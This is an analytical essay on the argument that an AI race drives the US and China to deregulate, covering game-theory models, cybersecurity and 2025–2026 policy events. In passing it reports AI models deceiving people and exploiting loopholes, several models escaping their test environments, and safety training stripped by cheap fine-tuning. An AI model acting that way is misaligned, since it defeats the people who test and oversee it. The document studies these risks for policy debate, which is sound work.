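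Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give better evidence for the same point in *Against racing to AGI*. They place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where level five can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They doubt that companies could reach level four or five within a few months. If they are right, a rival government could steal much of what the United States gained by racing. A defender of racing can accept this and propose to protect the models better, as Amodei did when he asked for stringent cybersecurity standards, but that concedes that at least one kind of regulation helps the leader.

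Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more careful version of the argument in 2024. He wrote that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that China might start a preventive war, that an American monopoly could help a domestic dictator, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be safe. Their last point is the central one, because a lead helps with safety only if the leader is willing to slow down, and a government that treats every delay as a danger may never do so.

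Another argument is that researchers need frontier models to make frontier models safe, because they can learn how powerful systems fail only by studying them, and because such systems may also do some of the research. Abiri replies that today's models still deceive people and exploit loopholes even though researchers have full access to them, so "the problem is not access but understanding". This reply is weak because researchers may need access even if access alone isn't enough.

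Abiri's claim that regulation can leave room for research is better supported. After the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists continued to experiment with recombinant DNA under containment rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Paul Berg, one of the organisers, reported in 2008 that no experiment had proved hazardous to public health. The comparison with AI is limited, however, because the biologists had no rival state trying to overtake them.

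Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer the argument about frontier access more directly. In a simple model they borrow from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, development is safe only while a developer can safely handle the most capable system it has built. Tests can warn that the next system will exceed that ability, but the warning is useless if competition prevents the developer from stopping.

Racing also leaves less time for safety research on each generation of models. Suppose researchers need twelve months with one generation to learn how to control it, and the next normally arrives after sixteen. If racing doubles the pace, the next generation arrives after eight months, before they have finished. AI systems that do safety research could make up some of the lost time, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to push most human and AI labour into building stronger models.

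They add that even perfectly obedient AI would not remove the other dangers of a race. Someone could use it to seize power, a rival could start a war to prevent that, and societies might break down under rapid change or gradually hand control to machines. Preventing these outcomes takes laws and negotiations, which governments can't speed up as easily as research.

The last argument for speed is that technical leads compound while safety discoveries spread freely, so a country that slows down loses its position and its rivals benefit from its safety research anyway. Abiri counters that early rules on nuclear, chemical and biological technology gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, stigmatised offensive programmes but allowed defensive research.

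But chemical weapons don't help their owners invent better chemical weapons, so this example doesn't address a technology that might improve itself. Abiri also claims that leadership in regulation becomes a strategic advantage, citing an Accenture report in which 43% of organisations said AI governance would help them industrialise and scale AI. Those organisations were describing what they expected for their own businesses, which isn't evidence about the balance of power.

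Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer a stronger reply. They argue that a small advantage in AI may not let one country dominate another, and that the rapid self-improvement that could create a large advantage would also make it harder for any government to stay in control. This weakens the argument for racing, but a short lead could still be decisive.

### If capabilities spread, what can one country's rules achieve?

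Abiri argues that a lead in AI will not last because the technology spreads quickly, but that spread also limits what safety rules can achieve. Suppose American law stops every American model from helping to make a pathogen, and six months later an equally capable Chinese model becomes available for download, so anyone who wants that help can get it. The law would have delayed this kind of misuse by six months, about as long as deregulation might have kept the United States ahead. Abiri describes the Regulation Sacrifice as trading permanent risks for temporary benefits, but in this case the benefit of the rule is temporary too.

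Gomes (2026) develops this objection in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. No single country is likely to contain open-weight models, and users can cheaply remove their safeguards. In one experiment he cites, researchers compromised a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. The model was closed, but OpenAI let customers adjust it, so banning open release would not have removed the weakness.

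Gomes also warns that restrictions can push people towards unmonitored models and suppliers. He points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips, and to a survey in which 69% of cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions make dangerous misuse more common. Restrictions can still reduce harm even if they stop only some users.

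One reply is that the leading country can slow the spread by better protecting its models against theft and distillation, which would both preserve its lead and delay misuse. This would do less to slow foreign developers who make the same discoveries themselves.

A country can also make itself harder to harm. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, fixing software vulnerabilities and preparing hospitals for epidemics provide some protection whichever country the attacker's model came from. These measures become more valuable if foreign models are going to become dangerous anyway. They are also among the easiest to combine with fast AI development, so the case for them supports regulation in general more than it supports slowing developers down.

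Abiri relies most on international coordination, writing that unilateral approaches are likely to prove inadequate. This is a reasonable response to the objection, but it makes the case less self-sufficient. The case was meant to show that deregulation fails even for a country that cares only about its own security, yet its remedy for misuse through foreign models depends partly on what other countries do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum face the same difficulty. They take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to race regardless, though they consider such certainty unrealistic.

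A developer's own system can cause an accident before any rival has copied it. A domestic rule can therefore prevent the first dangerous system from escaping during a test, even if it can't stop a foreign laboratory from repeating the mistake. The case for one country acting alone is strongest for rules that make developers secure and contain their most advanced systems, and weakest for rules that only stop domestic models from answering dangerous questions.

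### Weighing the harm against the speed

Most of Abiri's evidence, if correct, shows that certain rules reduce certain harms. The argument needs more than that: removing the rules must cost more security than the extra speed provides. If a rule delays a country's developers by *m* months relative to a rival, each month of lead is worth *v* in security, and dropping the rule causes additional harm *h*, then dropping it makes the country safer only when

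m × v > h

Abiri argues at length that *h* is greater than zero but never estimates it, or the value of a month's lead. Those estimates hardly matter for DNA screening, because it barely delays AI developers and so almost any reduction in harm justifies the rule. They matter more for a licence that would hold back every new model for six months, since someone who thinks AGI could decide the balance of power will put a high value on those months.

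Even when catastrophe is possible, whether to drop safety rules depends on how likely and how bad each outcome is. Suppose that dropping the rules makes a permanent loss of control over AI one percentage point more likely, and domination by a rival five points less likely. A government should then drop them only if it considers loss of control less than five times as bad as domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that human extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's victory. But Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials could come to tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red".

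LawAI, a legal research institute, accepts that security and innovation are sometimes in tension, and that both safety measures and deregulation can have real downsides. Amodei went further in 2023, telling the Senate that rigorous testing might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome". But he also proposed securing the supply of chips and the models themselves, to protect the American lead and give the country "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards". Under that plan, the lead would leave time for the delay, so a government could admit that safety rules slow development and still keep them.

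## Are the United States and China driving each other to deregulate?

Whether a country can safely adopt rules that slow its AI developers depends partly on what its rival does. Abiri's title plays on mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a nuclear first strike. In "mutually assured deregulation", each country deregulates to gain an advantage, which leaves all of them vulnerable.

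### The nuclear comparison

Under mutually assured destruction (MAD), a leader has no reason to attack because the enemy's surviving missiles would be expected to destroy the leader's own country. Abiri's account of the AI race also involves mutual vulnerability, but there the fear of falling behind leads each government to drop its safeguards. Nobody threatens to retaliate against a country for deregulating, so neither side has the reason to hold back that it has under MAD.

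Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), is closer to nuclear mutually assured destruction. They argue that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres, and that this threat should deter states from making such a bid. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the race to AGI between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produced the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage was the dominant equilibrium in the simplest version of the model. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that the United States could lower the risk of preventive attacks by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival.

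Abiri does not develop the comparison with deterrence and cites the source for MAIM only in a footnote. The mechanism Abiri names in the conclusion is the security dilemma, which Scharre had already applied to AI.

### Trap, mistake or stag hunt

A simple game shows what mutually assured deregulation would require. The payoffs are illustrative, not Abiri's. Suppose that deregulating gives a state a benefit *b* from faster development but harms it by *h* through accidents and misuse. It also harms the state's rival by *e* through lost position and dangers that cross borders. If both states keep their rules, each scores zero.

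Let *b* = 3, *h* = 1 and *e* = 4. Each state gains 2 by deregulating, whatever the other does. But if both deregulate, each also loses 4 because the other did, and ends at −2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting regardless of the other's choice, but both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. It arises only when *b* is greater than *h* and *b* − *h* is less than *e*.

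Now let *b* = 1 and *h* = 3. Deregulating leaves each state worse off by 2 whatever the other does, so a well-informed government would keep its rules even if its rival dropped them.

Abiri's title suggests a trap, but the more successful the paper's three refutations are, the less reason there is to believe in one. *b* is small if leads vanish within months and rules barely slow developers, and *h* is large if deregulation endangers the country that tries it. The abstract ends by saying that "the only way to win this game is not to play", but in a prisoner's dilemma a state gets the worst result, −4, if it is the only one that refuses to play.

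Abiri could reconcile the two by saying that leaders mistake the harmless game for the trap. On this reading, they believe that *b* = 3 and *h* = 1 when in fact *b* = 1 and *h* = 3, so both deregulate and end at −6. This fits Abiri's remarks about zero-sum bias and a false doctrine. But it makes the deregulation less mutual, since each government's own mistake is enough to explain why it deregulates.

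Whether leaders are in a real trap or have misjudged the costs also changes the remedy. Leaders in a real trap already understand their situation, so they need a treaty with inspections or penalties. If they have misjudged the costs, they need persuading, and a government that learns the true values can keep its rules without waiting for a treaty. It would still lose 4 if its rival deregulated, so it has a reason to share its evidence. Abiri recommends both a change of mind and international coordination, but doesn't distinguish the problems they would solve.

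The stag hunt fits the security dilemma better than either of these games. Hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. If *b* is still 1 and *h* is still 3, but a state also loses 4 by falling behind when it keeps its rules and its rival drops them, each state prefers to make the same choice as its rival. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Abiri cites on the security dilemma, used the stag hunt to explain it in 1978.

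| Game | Both regulate | Deregulates alone | Regulates alone | Both deregulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| No trap | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Stag hunt | 0 | −2 | −8 | −6 |

In a stag hunt, governments need reassurance about each other more than they need penalties. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* draws the same distinction between building nuclear weapons, which can be a prisoner's dilemma, and deciding whether to use them under mutually assured destruction, which is a stag hunt on certain assumptions.

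Writers on AI disagree about which game-theory model fits the competition between the two countries. An article in China-US Focus describes a prisoner's dilemma in which American policy has moved from "hitting the brakes" to "stepping on the gas". Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), prefer the stag hunt. For them, the stag, or shared prize, is partly the joint prevention of dangerous mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other's threat. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest under specific conditions, but leaves open whether those conditions hold.

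These conclusions depend on payoffs that each writer assumes and nobody has measured. For example, an article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense when the race is closer, because both powers would then obtain transformative AI at about the same time and the balance between them would survive. A hawk could reply that a few extra months are worth most when the race is close.

### What models of races say about rules

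The Anh Han and colleagues, in *To Regulate or Not* (2020), modelled a race among developers who choose between safe work, which costs more, and unsafe work, which is faster but risks a setback. Abiri quotes their warning that racing could lead people to ignore safety procedures. Their results are more mixed than the quotation suggests. When the race can be won soon, developers who ignore safety tend to win at society's expense, so rules may help. But developers' interests conflict with society's only at certain levels of risk, and in a long race, society gains under some conditions if developers take more risks.

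Rules can also benefit the companies that must follow them. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In the simplest version of their analysis, revenue rises with the safety of the finished product, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

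As an illustration, suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, which the two companies split equally, and a company pays *x*² to add *x* units. Without rules, each company adds 1 unit, so the product has a safety level of 2 and each company earns 4 − 1 = 3.

Now a regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 1.9 but sets no requirement for the developer. The developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist has to reach 1.9 anyway. The specialist still makes a small profit (3.8 − 3.61 = 0.19), so it stays in business, while the developer's profit rises to 3.8. The product is less safe than it was without the rule.

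If the regulator instead requires 1.2 units of safety from the developer and 2.4 from the finished product, each company adds 1.2 units and earns 4.8 − 1.44 = 3.36. Safety and both profits rise. Neither company would have invested that much alone, since it would have paid the full cost of its investment and received half the revenue, but the rule lets each rely on the other to invest too.

This supports Abiri's view that design matters, and does so better than most of the evidence in the article. In such a case *b* would be negative, and a state would lose by deregulating even before counting accidents. But Laufer and colleagues assume that safety earns money and leave out foreign competitors, so their model cannot show that rules would help a country win a race.

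### Has China deregulated?

For two countries to drive each other to deregulate, both have to be deregulating. Abiri claims that a "comparable, though not identical" dynamic operates in Beijing, and his main evidence is China's 2023 measures for generative AI. The draft would have imposed blanket licensing and held companies responsible for the truth of their models' output. The final version dropped both requirements but kept algorithm filings, security assessments and content rules, including adherence to "core socialist values".

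Beijing softened a draft in July 2023 rather than removing a safeguard, and the final measures still gave Chinese developers new duties. The timing doesn't suggest a spiral of deregulation either, because three months later Biden signed the executive order that added safety requirements in the United States.

In a footnote, Abiri concedes that the evidence on China is "more circumstantial" because policy-making there is opaque. Elsewhere, Abiri cites the delay to ERNIE Bot and calls the supposed lawlessness of Chinese AI "largely a myth". Both passages can be true if China slightly relaxed a strict system. But American officials would then be responding mostly to deregulation they had imagined, which supports the view that they are making a mistake rather than caught in a trap.

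China has since added rules. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in its metadata, the kind of provenance rule that Abiri favours. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening its monitoring of AI risks. In December 2025, regulators published draft rules that would require providers of humanlike chatbots to intervene when users show signs of dependence.

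However, the State Council listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. Registration has also become routine, and 346 generative AI services had completed it by March 2025, according to a news report that Abiri cites. Most of these rules concern content and consumers, so a government could enforce them strictly and still let its laboratories take large risks with frontier models.

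### American and European policy since August 2025

Some later events fit Abiri's thesis well. In December 2025, after failing to get a moratorium on state AI laws through Congress, Trump signed an executive order against them. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge the laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funds from some states. Trump had warned that approval processes in fifty states would leave American leadership in AI "DESTROYED IN ITS INFANCY".

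The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. This looks more like a general competition to loosen rules than a contest between the United States and China. American pressure may have contributed. Kevin Werbach wrote in Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that the Trump administration had attacked countries and international bodies that sought to coordinate on AI governance. He also observed that it had accepted more commercial cooperation between American and Chinese AI providers, which would be unusual for a government determined to win at any cost.

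In June 2026, American policy changed direction. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the best models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) described the result as licensing in practice.

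Washington kept a leading developer's best models off the market for 19 days, which it would not have done if it valued every month of speed above any gain in safety. It also acted without waiting for Beijing to promise the same, as it would have done if the two were caught in a prisoner's dilemma. But a single intervention does not amount to a settled system of safety rules.

Members of Congress have also proposed stricter laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. None has become law, so they are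 no better evidence of American policy than the failed moratorium was, but they do show that members of Congress still propose strict regulation despite the race narrative.

The EU gained powers over AI in 2026 while seeking to delay other duties. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that companies might still fail to report incidents like the July break-in at Hugging Face unless regulators interpret the Act's reporting duty in light of its purpose. The Act allows European regulators to share incident reports with their American counterparts.

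### Control without rules

Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who advised the Biden White House on science, argues that it is misleading to call the Trump administration's AI policy "deregulatory". In *The mirage of AI deregulation*, an editorial in *Science*, Nelson (2026) accepts that the administration rescinded Biden's safety policies and pressed allies to weaken theirs, but argues that it intervenes heavily through investments in private companies, immigration controls, research funding and the overriding of state laws. The abstract describes this as "hyper-regulation" that favours executive discretion over public accountability.

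The events of June closely fit the description Nelson had published in January 2026. Officials could hold back a model even with no published safety standard and no vote in Congress. By early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

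Abiri could answer that buying shares in a chip company doesn't make a model safer. The Regulation Sacrifice concerns safety rules, and a government can drop those while interfering in everything else. That reply is fair for 2025 but less so for June 2026, when the government did restrict models. Government discretion also does badly by Abiri's own standards, which favor clear rules because they reduce uncertainty and let companies plan. A developer that might have to withdraw a model without notice faces the delay of regulation without its predictability, and the public can't tell what the government tested.

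### The summit and proposals to slow down

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to start a dialogue on its risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that both governments had confirmed the channel but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

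The channel might prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would help in a stag hunt, but it does not limit development. According to *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026), both leaders rejected recent calls from the American technology industry to slow down.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. In September, after several incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower progress. These calls came from companies that had used the race to argue against rules a year earlier. The incidents seem to have changed some minds without any change in Chinese policy, as one would expect if the problem were that people had misjudged the risks. The companies still compete,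 however, and Connor Martin warned in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that conflicting incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies use a much stronger model to help build the next one. If only American companies waited, each pause would use up two or three months of a lead that is probably four to eight months. The United States would lose much less of its lead if China accepted something similar.

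In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) doubt that China would accept a deal that left it permanently in second place. They want Washington to use the threat of throttling to bring Beijing to a mutual agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose such agreements altogether and stress how much AI could add to a state's power. If they are right about the size of that gain, each side would also be strongly tempted to cheat.

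Supporters of a deal reply that it need not depend on trust. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, so that each side can be confident the other is also constrained. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can limit the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The incident channel includes no such checks.
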